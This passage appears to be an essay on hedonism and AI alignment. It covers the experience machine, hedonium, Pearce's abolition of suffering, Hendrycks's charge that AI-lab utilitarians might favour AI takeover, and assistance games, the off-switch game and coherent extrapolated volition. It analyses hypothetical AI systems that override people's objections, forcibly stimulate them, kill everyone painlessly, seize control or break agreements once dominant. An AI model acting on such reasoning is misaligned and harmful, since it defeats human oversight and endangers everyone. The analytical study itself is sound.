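Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that the wish to stay out of the machine comes from the pursuit of pleasure. On his view, pleasure shapes all our desires. Someone who has always been happier with real friends than with false ones may come to want real friends for their own sake. She would still want them in Nozick's imaginary case, where false friends would make her just as happy. Her refusal to enter the machine then shows only that she has a desire that usually leads to pleasure.

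This explanation depends on a strong claim about where desires come from, and some evidence counts against that claim. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, a 2011 post by Muehlhauser, describes rats that wanted very salty water the first time their bodies were short of salt, although they had never enjoyed it before. The origin of a desire also doesn't settle whether its object is good. Parents may have evolved to love their children because this helps pass on genes, but children still matter for their own sake.

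In a 2006 discussion of the machine, Roger Crisp suggested that people came to prize accomplishment because groups did better when they admired members who got useful things done. If so, we would think writing a novel was better than seeming to write one even if it wasn't. He also gave opponents of hedonism a better version of the thought experiment, which compares two lives that feel exactly the same. In one, a person really writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and loves others. In the other, a machine gives her the same experiences. Most people think the first life is better, but a hedonist has to say the two are equal.

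Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that the first life also does more for other people, so we may admire it morally and mistake our admiration for a judgment about what is good for the person living it. This explanation is plausible for the scientist, whose discoveries help others, but less so for the deceived father, whose life we pity because of what he himself is missing.

People may also refuse to plug in for moral reasons, so a refusal doesn't necessarily show that they value reality. Even a hedonistic utilitarian might refuse Nozick's offer, because by staying outside she could persuade two other people to plug in and so add more happiness than by going in herself.

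Some hedonists think the machine might kill its user. Bramble worries that it could replace her consciousness with a different one. Christopher Belshaw points out that an ordinary person would find it odd to suddenly rival Proust, so the machine would have to change much of her memory and personality to convince her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that Nozick's story implies that she survives. That is a fair answer about a thought experiment, but stipulating that the user survives would not make a real machine safe. A hedonist would have good reason to fear a machine that produced bliss by replacing her with someone else.

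Neil Sinhababu goes further and argues against relying on intuitions. He argues that people disagree so widely about fundamental moral questions that many of them must be wrong, so their ordinary ways of forming moral beliefs must be unreliable. But he thinks they can learn that pleasure is good by attending to what it is like, just as they can learn by introspection what a colour looks like. If such introspection is the only reliable source of moral knowledge, then pleasure is the only thing we know to be good, and the intuition that reality matters too is unreliable.

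This is a serious reply because it doesn't depend on explaining why each person refuses. But it seems to prove less than hedonism requires. Even if introspection shows that pleasure is good, it can't show that nothing else is, because it reveals only experiences and the disputed goods lie outside them. Sinhababu needs his general scepticism to rule out all other goods, but someone that sceptical might also doubt that we can observe pleasure's goodness, since we may observe only that we like it.

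### Pills and pleasure machines

Alignment writers took up the experience machine because it seemed to show what was wrong with telling an AI to make people happy. In the 2007 post *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky recalls a conversation some years earlier with the futurist Gregory Stock, who had predicted that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible, but said he wouldn't take them. Stock answered that they would be so much more fun that real science couldn't compete. Yudkowsky said that in that case he would make sure never to take them.

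Stock was predicting what people would enjoy, while Yudkowsky was saying what he wanted. A more enjoyable pill would not persuade someone who wants to discover things, not just the enjoyable feeling of having discovered them.

Yudkowsky accepts that people tend to do what makes them happy, but denies that happiness must therefore be their only reason. If he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post, less pain is one consequence, but it need not be the only one he cares about. Reducing all value to happiness would require showing that nothing else ever matters for its own sake, which is much harder than showing that happiness is usually involved.

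He thinks real things are valuable only if someone experiences them. A screensaver that makes beautiful pictures nobody ever sees has no value in his view. A scientific discovery has its full value only if it is genuine and somebody takes joy in it. A machine that filled the universe with unread proofs would therefore fail by his standards, as would one that handed out the pills.

Yudkowsky also cares how people reach their happiness. He would think less of a future in which a hidden puppet master had arranged people's lives, even if they never found out and felt just the same. If only pleasure mattered, that future would be as good as one without the puppet master. He thinks this matters if there will be agents powerful enough to alter people's futures without their knowledge.

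Muehlhauser's post uses two steps to change the minds of people who think a superintelligence should simply maximise pleasure. First he asks whether they would accept a machine that would give them "maximal, beyond-orgasmic pleasure" for the rest of an abnormally long life. Its makers would send them into deep space at nearly the speed of light so nobody could ever interfere. Most people refuse, and begin to realise that they also want to visit Costa Rica or help the people they love. Because people can be wrong about their own desires, he then presents evidence that wanting and liking are separate processes in the brain. He concludes that people desire more than pleasure, so programming an AI to maximise pleasure would not make it safe.

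His machine is less attractive than Nozick's because it offers pleasure without the experience of living a life. One commenter complained that the word "machine" makes people picture a morphine pump. Another said he would mind losing other people, but would probably still choose a perfect private world over his present life if those were the only options.

Another commenter raised a more serious problem. The post answers the argument that people ultimately desire only pleasure and that an AI should maximise whatever people ultimately desire. But a hedonistic utilitarian can hold that pleasure is good whether or not anyone wants it. Her view is consistent with the evidence about wanting and liking, which shows that people have other desires. Muehlhauser therefore gives strong reasons against a pleasure maximiser to someone who wants AI to serve human desires, but very weak ones to someone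 who thinks those desires are misguided.

### A machine nobody can refuse

Nozick's customer chooses whether to enter the machine and which experiences to have, and in his first version she comes out every two years. The woman in the bed had none of these choices, and even someone who would gladly accept Nozick's offer could object to that.

A 2021 survey by Kelly Inglis, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, used a scenario closer to the feared outcome. Inglis asked people at a Chinese university to imagine a machine that gives a constant high, like heroin, with no virtual world, and a future in which every sentient being is connected to one. Only 5.3 per cent thought this was a good future that we should want to bring about. The figure is much lower than in any survey of Nozick's own machine, but it doesn't measure only how much people value reality. Respondents may also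 have been judging the morality of connecting everyone, or have found the life disgusting or dull.

A person can refuse Nozick's offer without thinking that life in the machine would be bad, and can even think it would be better for many people than the lives they have. Nozick asks only whether life in the machine would be the best life, or tied for best, and he says that a short stay might be useful or pleasant. Someone in constant pain could reasonably plug in while believing that reality matters a great deal.

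We also can't tell from people's refusals beforehand what they would say afterwards. If De Brigard's results are a guide, about half the people an AI had secretly connected might ask to stay once they learned the truth. An AI that connected people gradually might meet less and less resistance, since Weijers found that most people would enter the machine once their families and friends had. Neither outcome would show that connecting people was good for them, because familiarity and loneliness could produce the same answers.

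Nozick's argument can give designers a reason for caution even if it doesn't refute hedonism. Suppose a person's life as it is would be worth 7, whether or not hedonism is true. Under stimulation it would be worth 10 if hedonism is true, but only 2 if reality and achievement matter as well. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the two theories' values can be compared. With a 60 per cent chance that hedonism is true, stimulation is worth 6.8 on average, slightly less than leaving her alone. Stimulation has the higher average value only if the chance is above 62.5 per cent, so a designer who thought hedonism was probably true could still decide against it.

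## Those who would welcome it: hedonium and the abolition of suffering

A designer who was certain of hedonism would have no such reason to hold back, and might deliberately build a machine to fill the world with pleasure. Few people want this outcome, but the argument for it starts from premises that many people accept individually.

### From three premises to hedonium

The case for making hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources, rests on three premises:

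1. Only pleasure is good in itself.
2. The value of different beings' pleasure adds up.
3. Resources should go wherever they produce the most value.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the resources that support one human life worth 10 could instead support 1,000 simple systems worth 1 each. If only pleasure is good, the person's friendships and achievements matter only for the pleasure they bring, which the 10 already includes. If value adds up, the systems are worth 1,000 together. And if resources should go where they produce the most value, the systems should replace the person, because keeping her alive produces 990 less value. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact numbers, since it would still follow if her life were worth 500.

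Bostrom (2014), in *Science AMA series*, describes how a machine could produce pleasure using few resources. It could simulate only the reward circuitry and leave out whatever pleasure doesn't require, perhaps including memory, perception and language. It could also omit the fine detail of neurons, look up the results of common calculations instead of repeating them, or have many minds share most of their machinery. The machine would check each shortcut against its definition of pleasure. If that definition were slightly wrong, a shortcut could remove the feeling from every mind at once without the machine detecting the loss.

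This risk limits what the arithmetic can show. Suppose the simple systems are all alike, so either all of them feel pleasure or none do. If the chance that they do is 1 per cent, their expected value is 10, the same as the human life. At any lower chance, the human life is the better use of the resources, even for someone who accepts all three premises.

The best hedonium might consist of giant minds rather than small ones. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that a few giant minds would be most efficient if wellbeing grows faster than the resources required as minds get bigger, while a vast number of tiny minds would be most efficient if it grows more slowly. They think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds turned out to be best.

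They also give an evolutionary reason to think that engineered pleasures could be far stronger than ours. An animal can lose all its remaining chances to reproduce in a few moments in a fire, but no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much. Natural selection therefore favored intense pain more than intense pleasure. Engineers would not have to preserve this imbalance, and might make pleasures as strong as the worst torments.

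Shulman and Bostrom call a being that turns resources into wellbeing with superhuman efficiency a "super-beneficiary". The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that they conflate two ways digital minds could outweigh us. A single digital mind might gain more than any human from the same resources, or a great many ordinary ones might outweigh humanity by their numbers. Only the second case depends on adding up value across beings, so someone who rejects that kind of adding could still find that a single super-beneficiary has a stronger claim than she does.

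### Ways to resist the argument

People who refuse Nozick's experience machine usually deny that pleasure is the only good. That may not be enough to justify keeping the human life in the example, because 1,000 units of pleasure might still outweigh one person's pleasure, knowledge and friendships. They would also have to argue that pleasure is worth little by itself, or that no amount of it makes up for losing the other goods.

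Some critics say that pleasure detached from a life is worth little. A machine could, for example, run a student's joy at passing her exams on a loop, without simulating her years of study, the friends she tells, or her memories. Utilitarians often describe their goal as a future full of happy lives. For now, this is much the same as maximising pleasure, because only creatures with lives feel pleasure, but hedonium would feel pleasure without having a life.

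A hedonist can reply that pleasure may require consciousness, and that consciousness may require memories and plans, so even the most efficient way to produce pleasure might involve a life. But this reply depends on minds happening to work that way. Someone who would reject the looping student even if she were possible values something besides pleasure. The critic has a problem too, because if pleasure counts only within a life that has memories and plans, the pleasure of many animals may not count.

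The claim that value adds up is also open to dispute. Someone who judges an outcome by its average wellbeing would prefer the human, at 10, to the simple systems, at 1 each. But she would prefer the systems if engineers made them worth 11 each. Others doubt that identical copies of an experience add any value, which a later section discusses.

One can also accept that hedonium would contain more value but deny that anyone has a duty to make it. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". On this view, a person who dies to make room for a new mind has a complaint that a mind that never exists cannot have. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version would give us no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change. A weaker version gives extra weight to people who already exist, but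 in the example that weight would have to exceed 100 to save the human.

People who believe in moral rights can say that a person may give up her own resources for others' benefit but that nobody may take them from her. This view rules out a machine that converts people by force. It offers less protection if digital minds already exist and have the same moral status as we do, because humans could then lose nearly everything under rules that most people now regard as fair. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a government that pays everyone an equal basic income while digital minds multiply. The payment would have to fall until it could no longer keep a human alive, though it might still support a digital mind. The digital minds would also have most of the votes.

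### The case for wanting it

The British philosopher David Pearce uses the name "utilitronium" for much the same thing as hedonium. Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, suggests that the idea doesn't appeal to people partly because they expect to lose their identity. But people rarely complain, he says, that sexual ecstasy lasts too long or that they lose their sense of identity during it. He asks whether anyone should want a far more intense experience to stop if it were available indefinitely. He adds that a utilitarian who counts future pleasure as much as present pleasure can't dismiss the idea on the grounds that the technology is centuries away.

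The comparison makes it plausible that hedonium would feel wonderful, and its critics can accept that. But people enjoy ecstasy as an episode in a life they return to, so their wish for more of it doesn't show that they would give up everything else in that life.

Advocates of hedonium also make a more ambitious argument, that people already want it and engineers should therefore align AI to bring it about. The argument relies on valence, or how good or bad an experience feels to the one who has it. People who had only ever seen one kind of banknote would judge a pile of money by its size. Offered a small pile of notes worth much more, they would choose wrongly by their own standards. Advocates think we make the same mistake about variety, which we value because sameness usually bores us. They argue that if every second is equally pleasant, five seconds on a beach and five by a waterfall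 are no better than ten on the beach, even though they sound better, because any boredom is already counted in how pleasant each second is.

They treat our attachment to humanity in the same way. In a million years our descendants might belong to another species, and most people would still want them to be happy. Anyone who gives up both attachments may come to prefer a lifetime of staring at a wall in perfect bliss to an ordinary life, which is close to favoring hedonium.

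This argument exposes a real error, because people who imagine endless bliss often add a boredom that the description rules out. But in this argument, valence means how much someone would prefer to live a moment again. A mother may want to relive the birth of her daughter partly because the daughter is real, so the moment she would choose to relive may not be the one that felt best. We prefer more valence by definition, then, but it isn't obvious that hedonium would contain the most.

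The argument also assumes that the value of a life is the sum of the value of its moments. Its supporters reason that a full description of everyone's experiences leaves nothing out. Even if they are right, that description includes the order of the experiences, so people can prefer Nozick's improving life to his declining one without getting any facts wrong.

Utilitarians can also appeal to their record. Bentham's Bulldog, in *All My Writings On Utilitarianism*, points out that Bentham supported legalising homosexuality in the late 1700s, that Mill was among the first members of parliament to support votes for women, and that Peter Singer has led opposition to factory farming. This record is a good reason to listen to utilitarians when their conclusions sound strange, but a weaker reason to accept hedonium, because in these cases they called for more concern for existing beings, whom hedonium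 would replace.

### A galaxy for everyone else

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses telling an AI to find out what is objectively right and do it. If hedonistic utilitarianism turned out to be right, the AI might convert the accessible universe into hedonium, and we would probably all die. *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Haggstrom, 2014) quotes Bostrom's suggested compromise of setting aside a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, for humans and other animals. About a hundred billion other galaxies would still become hedonium, so the preserve would reduce the total pleasure by roughly one part in a hundred billion.

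Bostrom says someone could prefer this compromise and still place great weight on morality. Haggstrom disagrees. He thinks only the Milky Way is relevant to the choice, because the other galaxies are the same whether or not we keep the preserve. Keeping the preserve might mean that 10²⁴ beings thrive there instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, keeping it would be by far the most immoral act anyone on Earth had ever committed. He compares Bostrom's appeal to fractions to excusing a murder because more than seven billion people are still alive. But he admits he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve.

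Haggstrom is right that a convinced total utilitarian can't recommend the preserve as the best outcome. It makes more sense as a bargain between people who disagree, or as a hedge by someone who isn't sure what is right. Shulman and Bostrom defend a later version in these terms. In their example, digital minds receive 99.99 per cent of resources and humans receive 0.01 per cent. For a total utilitarian, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the digital minds everything. For humans, it may be over 90 per cent as good as having everything themselves, because advanced AI would make even their share far larger than all of today's wealth.

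If each side sees no value in the other taking everything, a total utilitarian does better with the bargain unless her side has more than a 99.99 per cent chance of winning outright. Humans do better with it unless their chance is above about 90 per cent. Nearly everyone should therefore agree while the outcome is uncertain. But a superintelligence that already controlled the world would be above its threshold and would gain by breaking the agreement.

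Shulman and Bostrom recognise that stability is the harder problem. One of their suggestions is to create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. They acknowledge that designing minds to consent may itself be objectionable.

Pearce proposes a similar division, with hedonium everywhere except the region living beings occupy. He expects little opposition, since most people wouldn't mind if someone converted a rock on the far side of the Moon into hedonium. They might object more if they expected their descendants to need the material.

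### Pearce's gradients of bliss

In 1995 Pearce published an online manifesto calling for biotechnology to end suffering in all sentient life, but he doesn't want to turn living beings into hedonium. *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce and Joy, 2025) discusses the plan, which would replace the biology of pain with what he calls information-sensitive gradients of bliss, in which things would still feel better or worse but nothing would feel bad.

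*Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness* (Pearce and Raal, 2025) suggests, using rough numbers, that if people's moods now range from −10 to +10, genetic engineering might eventually give them a range from +70 to +100. A woman who touched a hot stove might then drop from, say, 95 to 72 instead of from 5 to −8. The drop would still prompt her to move her hand, but she would feel far better than anyone does today.

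Pearce wants gradients mainly because he thinks intelligence depends on responding differently to good and bad news, which people could not do if every state were equally rewarding. Gradients would also let people keep their memories, relationships and most of what they value, all of which hedonium would eliminate. Uniform bliss would be hard to sustain, too, because orgasmic pleasure isn't about anything in the world, and people in permanent ecstasy would look after the world poorly. Pearce also observes that hedonium inspires only a rare kind of person, one drawn to simple and elegant systems.

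These are good reasons to prefer gradients, but a drop from one degree of bliss to a lower one may not protect people as well as pain does. One of Pearce's models is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels little pain and often burned herself without noticing. A milder signal would be safer than no signal, as long as people still acted on it quickly.

Pearce sorts the ways of raising mood into "genes, drugs or electrodes". He rejects electrodes because the bliss would be uniform and would seem to make a mockery of human relationships. He would welcome a better drug, but only as a stopgap. *Wireheading Done Right*, an essay sympathetic to lasting artificial happiness, explains why current drugs fail. They lose their effect with repeated use, and they leave the opposite mood behind when they wear off. Stimulants also reinforce whatever a person is doing, so someone may repeat one enjoyable task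 for tens of hours. They can narrow a person's sense of self to the present moment, until she no longer cares about her old age. The essay claims that electrodes don't lose their effect, though the animal evidence is mixed. Pearce prefers genetic changes because they might avoid these problems by raising a person's baseline mood from birth.

Many people think that life needs some suffering, if only for contrast. Pearce replies that nobody tells a person in chronic pain that she isn't really suffering because she has never been happy, and that the difference between +70 and +100 would provide plenty of contrast. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* reports that some nineteenth-century doctors defended labour pains as beneficial, and that a medical journal published the view in 1847 that pain was vital to surgery. These examples show that people can mistake a familiar pain for a necessary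 one, but some pain may still be necessary. Grief, for example, may be harder to separate from love than pain is from surgery.

He also asks people to imagine meeting aliens who have lived for ages without suffering, and asks whether they would urge the aliens to bring it back. He expects that hardly anyone would, and concludes that attachment to the status quo explains much of the resistance to his plan. Another explanation is that people think they shouldn't redesign somebody else's civilisation. Someone who thinks this wouldn't interfere with the aliens, and would also want others not to interfere with her.

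Pearce says that a higher baseline wouldn't commit anybody to someone else's idea of paradise, but he calls this the "homely story" he tells conservative audiences. When Joy asks whether human or human-like minds have any place in the future, he says no, and that humans should be "reprogrammed or retired", along with the rest of the animal kingdom. He points out that genes for suffering will persist unless prospective parents everywhere agree to edit their children's genomes. A voluntary programme could make many people happier, but it couldn't guarantee an end to suffering as long as some parents refused.

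### Animals that cannot agree

Most suffering may occur in animals, so Pearce wants to abolish it on farms and in the wild. For farms, he relies mainly on cultured meat, which he thinks will probably displace animal agriculture later this century and make a ban on it easy to accept.

Wild animals are a much harder case. Pearce's main tool is the gene drive, a piece of engineered DNA that copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit it rather than the usual half or so. It can spread through a wild population even if it makes survival or reproduction harder. Pearce hopes that gene drives could lower animals' capacity for pain, control their fertility and end predation. Fertility control would be essential, because without predators many populations would grow until they starved.

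Animals can't consent to this, so when Pearce speaks of gaining global consent, or at least acquiescence, he must mean human consent. His supporters can point out that animals never agreed to starvation and parasites either, and that vets treat animals without consent. But a vet treats one animal for its own benefit and can stop if the treatment goes wrong. A gene drive is designed to spread by itself, and it changes animals that don't yet exist.

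Theories of wellbeing disagree about what a lion would lose if it no longer hunted. A hedonist would say it loses nothing if it feels at least as good without hunting. A perfectionist would say it loses a large part of what it is to be a lion, although the gazelle gains the rest of its life. Even someone who thinks the gazelle's gain matters more has reason to be cautious, since nobody has built an ecosystem without predators. Pearce proposes testing the idea in closed artificial biospheres first, and says such studies are still wholly theoretical. He expects suffering to last for several more centuries.

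### A machine that only minimises suffering

Pearce is a negative utilitarian, so he gives reducing suffering priority over increasing happiness. An AI that aimed only to reduce suffering would behave like Muehlhauser and Helm's genie, which kills everyone painlessly. Suppose each of eight billion people has 8 units of pleasure and 2 of suffering. Most people would call that a good world, but a machine that counts only suffering would choose an empty planet, because that has zero units of suffering instead of 16 billion. It would make the same choice if the only suffering were one person's headache. Forbidding it to kill wouldn't help much, because permanently anaesthetising everyone would also eliminate suffering.

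Philosophers call this the benevolent world-destroyer argument, and Pearce doesn't deny its force. He says he would press a hypothetical off-switch for all suffering, although in practice he wants the law to protect the sanctity of life. Under lexical negative utilitarianism, a version of his view, happiness breaks ties between outcomes with equal suffering, so a blissful world without suffering would be better than an empty one. But his programme would reach that world only after centuries of suffering, which a machine could prevent by painlessly killing everyone today. Pearce says killing everyone would be easier than reprogramming the biosphere.

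Pearce argues that negative utilitarians have a practical reason to want humanity to survive, because only humans or their superintelligent successors could end the suffering of other animals. This is a sound argument for people who have no way to end all life, but it would not restrain a machine that could end all life itself.

Even a machine that counted pleasure as well as suffering might reach the same result. Haggstrom imagines an AI that discovers that every sentient being suffers more than it enjoys, so the best possible total is zero. He notes that most people report being happy, but thinks evolution could have deluded them. That is possible for humans, but the scenario requires the balance to be negative for every being that could ever exist, and delusions produced by evolution aren't evidence about minds that engineers design for pleasure. An AI that thought existing lives were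 bad would be more likely to replace them with hedonium than with nothing.

Pearce argues that classical utilitarians, who count both pleasure and suffering, are the greater long-term threat to intelligent life. Once suffering is gone, a negative utilitarian has no further duties, but a classical utilitarian must go on until she has converted everything she can reach into hedonium. The comparison is fair for a world without suffering, but while suffering still exists, a powerful negative utilitarian machine has a reason to act immediately.

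### Hendrycks's charge and the replies

In September 2026 the argument turned to the people who build AI. In *Suicidal Compassion*, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026) charges that utilitarians at AI companies are endangering humanity. He accepts that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse human extinction, and that their ideal may resemble Bostrom's preserve. But he thinks nobody can control the future that precisely. If utilitarians had to choose between guaranteed human survival and the chance of a cosmos full of blissful AIs, some might decide the risk was worth taking.

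The arithmetic of total utilitarianism supports him. Suppose a future under permanent human control is worth 1 and a cosmos of blissful AIs is worth 10,000. A gamble that yields either that cosmos or nothing is worth taking if its chance of success is above 1 in 10,000.

Hendrycks describes a case in which the public votes to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in charge. A utilitarian who thought this would lock in a much worse future might release AIs capable of taking control. He cites Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog and argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because he thinks they are more likely to answer moral questions correctly. He also cites Tom Davidson, who wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, though Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI rule with rule by a single person, not with democracy.

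As evidence of influence, he points to the many people in senior positions at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with ties to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible. He also cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they believe AI will be morally superior, and another 5 per cent because they believe it will be fitter to survive. One researcher's estimates are weak evidence of what a whole profession believes, and membership of a movement doesn't reliably predict what someone would do in an emergency. But a few people with enough access could release a system, so the charge doesn't depend on such views being common.

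Effective altruists discussed the article on their forum in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. The person who shared it called it well informed and said the movement needed an answer. The replies come from ordinary readers, not from the people Hendrycks names. One reader wrote that effective altruists are almost obsessively worried about human extinction, and that a utilitarian might want humans to stay in control because AIs might be incapable of wellbeing, might suffer, or might fail to create a flourishing future.

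Pearce believes that digital computers can never combine scraps of experience into a unified mind, and that a universe of digital hedonium would therefore contain no pleasure. He calls this a minority view, but even a utilitarian who finds it only fairly likely has a strong reason not to replace humans with software.

The same commenter complained that Hendrycks treats utilitarianism as false because it has a conclusion he dislikes. The commenter noted that slave owners would also have disliked what impartial concern for others implied. The commenter is right that unpopularity doesn't refute a theory, but Hendrycks also has a democratic objection, which doesn't depend on utilitarianism being false. Even people with the correct theory of morality may have no right to gamble with everyone else's lives.

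Hendrycks recommends that AIs follow common-sense morality, and proposes a theory called Eigenism, under which each individual gives more weight to the wellbeing of those closely connected to it. He also suggests that once machines can do most AI research, the US government should block the influence of utilitarians within AI companies. One commenter objected that Eigenism seems to permit favouring one's own sex or race. Hendrycks denies that it supports racism, but the commenter cited a paper on the theory with a table in which a family dog has about 75 per cent of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. If that reading is right, Eigenism is much further from common sense than Hendrycks suggests.

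Another commenter argued that even someone who wants blissful AIs to inherit the universe should oppose a rush to build superintelligence. An AI whose goals have gone wrong will pursue them anyway, and they probably won't include anybody's wellbeing. A utilitarian who thinks human control is temporary therefore has good reason to wait, since a century's delay is short compared with billions of years of bliss. Hendrycks is worried about the utilitarian who thinks human control would be permanent, because she could lose nearly everything she values by waiting.

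## Satisfying preferences instead, and how preferences can be rewritten

Hedonium, electrodes and gradients of bliss are all meant to change how beings feel. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), most alignment work aims instead to satisfy people's preferences. Hardly anybody wants a machine to force happiness on them, so this aim seems to rule out forced contentment.

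Pleasure is a state of a person, so a machine can increase it by acting on her brain alone. A preference is about how the world should be, so whether it is satisfied depends on how the world is, not on how she feels. If a father wants his daughter to recover, his preference is satisfied if she recovers in a distant hospital, even if he never finds out, but not if she dies and a machine sends him a forged letter saying she is well.

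Suppose a woman tells her home-care machine that she doesn't want electrical stimulation, and it stimulates her anyway. If her pleasure rises from 6 to 10, a machine that maximises pleasure would count this as a benefit. It would count her objection only as a moment of displeasure that the stimulation will end. A machine that satisfies preferences would count the same act as a harm, because she didn't want it done to her.

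### Machines that are unsure what people want

Stuart Russell proposes building machines whose only aim is for people to get what they want. The machines start out unsure what that is and have to learn it, largely by watching what people do. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, turned this idea into a mathematical model that researchers now usually call an assistance game.

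An older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, watches someone act and works out what reward would make her behaviour sensible. But a robot that simply adopted the reward it inferred would see people reach for coffee in the morning and want coffee itself. In an assistance game, the robot always has the same objective, which is to bring about what the human values. The game goes as follows:

1. It starts with a state of the world and a parameter *θ*, which determines how much the human values each outcome. Both players know how likely each value of *θ* is, but only the human knows the actual one.
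2. At each step, both players see the state of the world and choose an action.
3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and *θ*.
4. Each sees what the other did, the robot revises its beliefs about *θ*, and the world moves to its next state.

Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth *θ* to her and a staple 1 − *θ*. If *θ* is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples, and on her own she would make two of them, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that expects her to act only for immediate reward would conclude that *θ* could be anything below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9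 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she gains 4.1 from the robot's work after giving up 0.02 on her own.

Uncertainty also gives the robot a reason to let people stop it. Suppose the home-care machine thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that stimulation is worth 10 to the woman and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead without asking is worth 4 on average. If the machine proposes the plan and leaves its off switch working, she will stop it whenever the plan is bad for her, so the average rises to 7. If she makes the wrong decision 30 per cent of the time, the average falls back to 4 and the machine gains nothing by consulting her. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows more generally that an uncertain robot has an incentive not to disable its off switch, provided the human isn't too irrational.

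To learn people's preferences from their behaviour, a machine needs a model of how the two are related. The usual model, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe it, is that people choose an option with probability proportional to exp(*β* × its expected value). When *β* is zero, people choose at random, and as *β* grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. If a mountain walk is worth 4 more to someone than an evening at home, and *β* is 0.5, she will choose the walk 88 per cent of the time, so one evening at home is weak evidence that she dislikes mountains.

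People make systematic mistakes as well as random ones, and a machine can't easily distinguish a mistake from a preference. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that even a bias towards simple explanations doesn't rule out the hypothesis that people reliably choose what they least want. A machine that acted on this hypothesis would treat a person's refusal of electrodes as a request for them. Asking people directly doesn't avoid the problem, because the wording of a question can affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when doctors describe it by its survival rate than by its death rate, although the odds are the same.

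Another difficulty is that when a robot serves many people, someone may get more of what she wants by exaggerating her wishes. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) note in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply here. They study a version in which each person first chooses an option for herself and the robot then maximises everyone's total utility. This discourages people from misleading the robot, because a person who pretends to want something has to choose it for herself.

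The model has become more practical. Early studies used about ten or fewer possible goals, such as collecting lemons in a small grid, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant to learn together over repeated rounds, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies a robot that acts after seeing what the human does.

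### What people would want if they knew more

People often ask for things that won't get them what they want. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and chooses box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows where the diamond is doesn't help Fred by handing him box A. Fred decided on box A, but his volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts, was box B.

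*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed this kind of reasoning as the objective for a powerful AI. The AI would predict what people would choose if they knew more, thought faster, had spent longer growing up together and were "more the people we wished we were". According to LessWrong, it would repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole, look for the desires that converge, and act on those instead of on anyone's instructions.

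If everyone who fully understood the electrodes would come to want them, coherent extrapolated volition could therefore give the machine a reason to install them, even over people's strong objections. Pearce might expect informed people to choose something like his gradients of bliss, whereas Nozick would expect them to keep valuing reality. The proposal forbids forced contentment only if people like Nozick are right about what humanity would want.

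The machine would also have to decide what counts as an improvement in a person. A man may think ten years of philosophy would make him wiser, while his sister thinks ten years of prayer would do the same for her. Using each person's own ideal avoids imposing an outsider's standard, but may leave the two disagreeing more than before. Requiring convergence gives some protection, since a machine that finds no agreement about pleasure has no mandate to impose it. But that protection depends on how accurate the prediction is, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is far from clear how anyone would put the idea into practice.

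### The summit and the sofa

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define *θ*, which represents what the human wants, as static. The robot can learn *θ* but can't change it. Real people's preferences change, and a machine can help change them.

A woman might value being on a mountain summit at 10 and being on her sofa at 0. The effort of reaching the summit would subtract 6. Taking a certain drug would subtract only 1, and would make her value the sofa at 10 and the summit at 0. A machine could score her options by her preferences at the start, her preferences afterwards, or the average of the two.

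| Option | Initial preferences | Later preferences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb without the drug | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Stay on the sofa without the drug | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the drug and stay on the sofa | −1 | 9 | 4 |
| Take the drug and climb | 3 | −7 | −2 |

Her initial preferences favour climbing, but her later ones favour taking the drug and staying at home, because she would then have what she wanted without the effort of climbing. Averaging the two scores for each plan leaves the plans tied at 4, so a slightly cheaper drug would win. A more cautious way to count both sets of preferences is to judge each plan by its lower score, which favours the climb (4) over the drug (−1).

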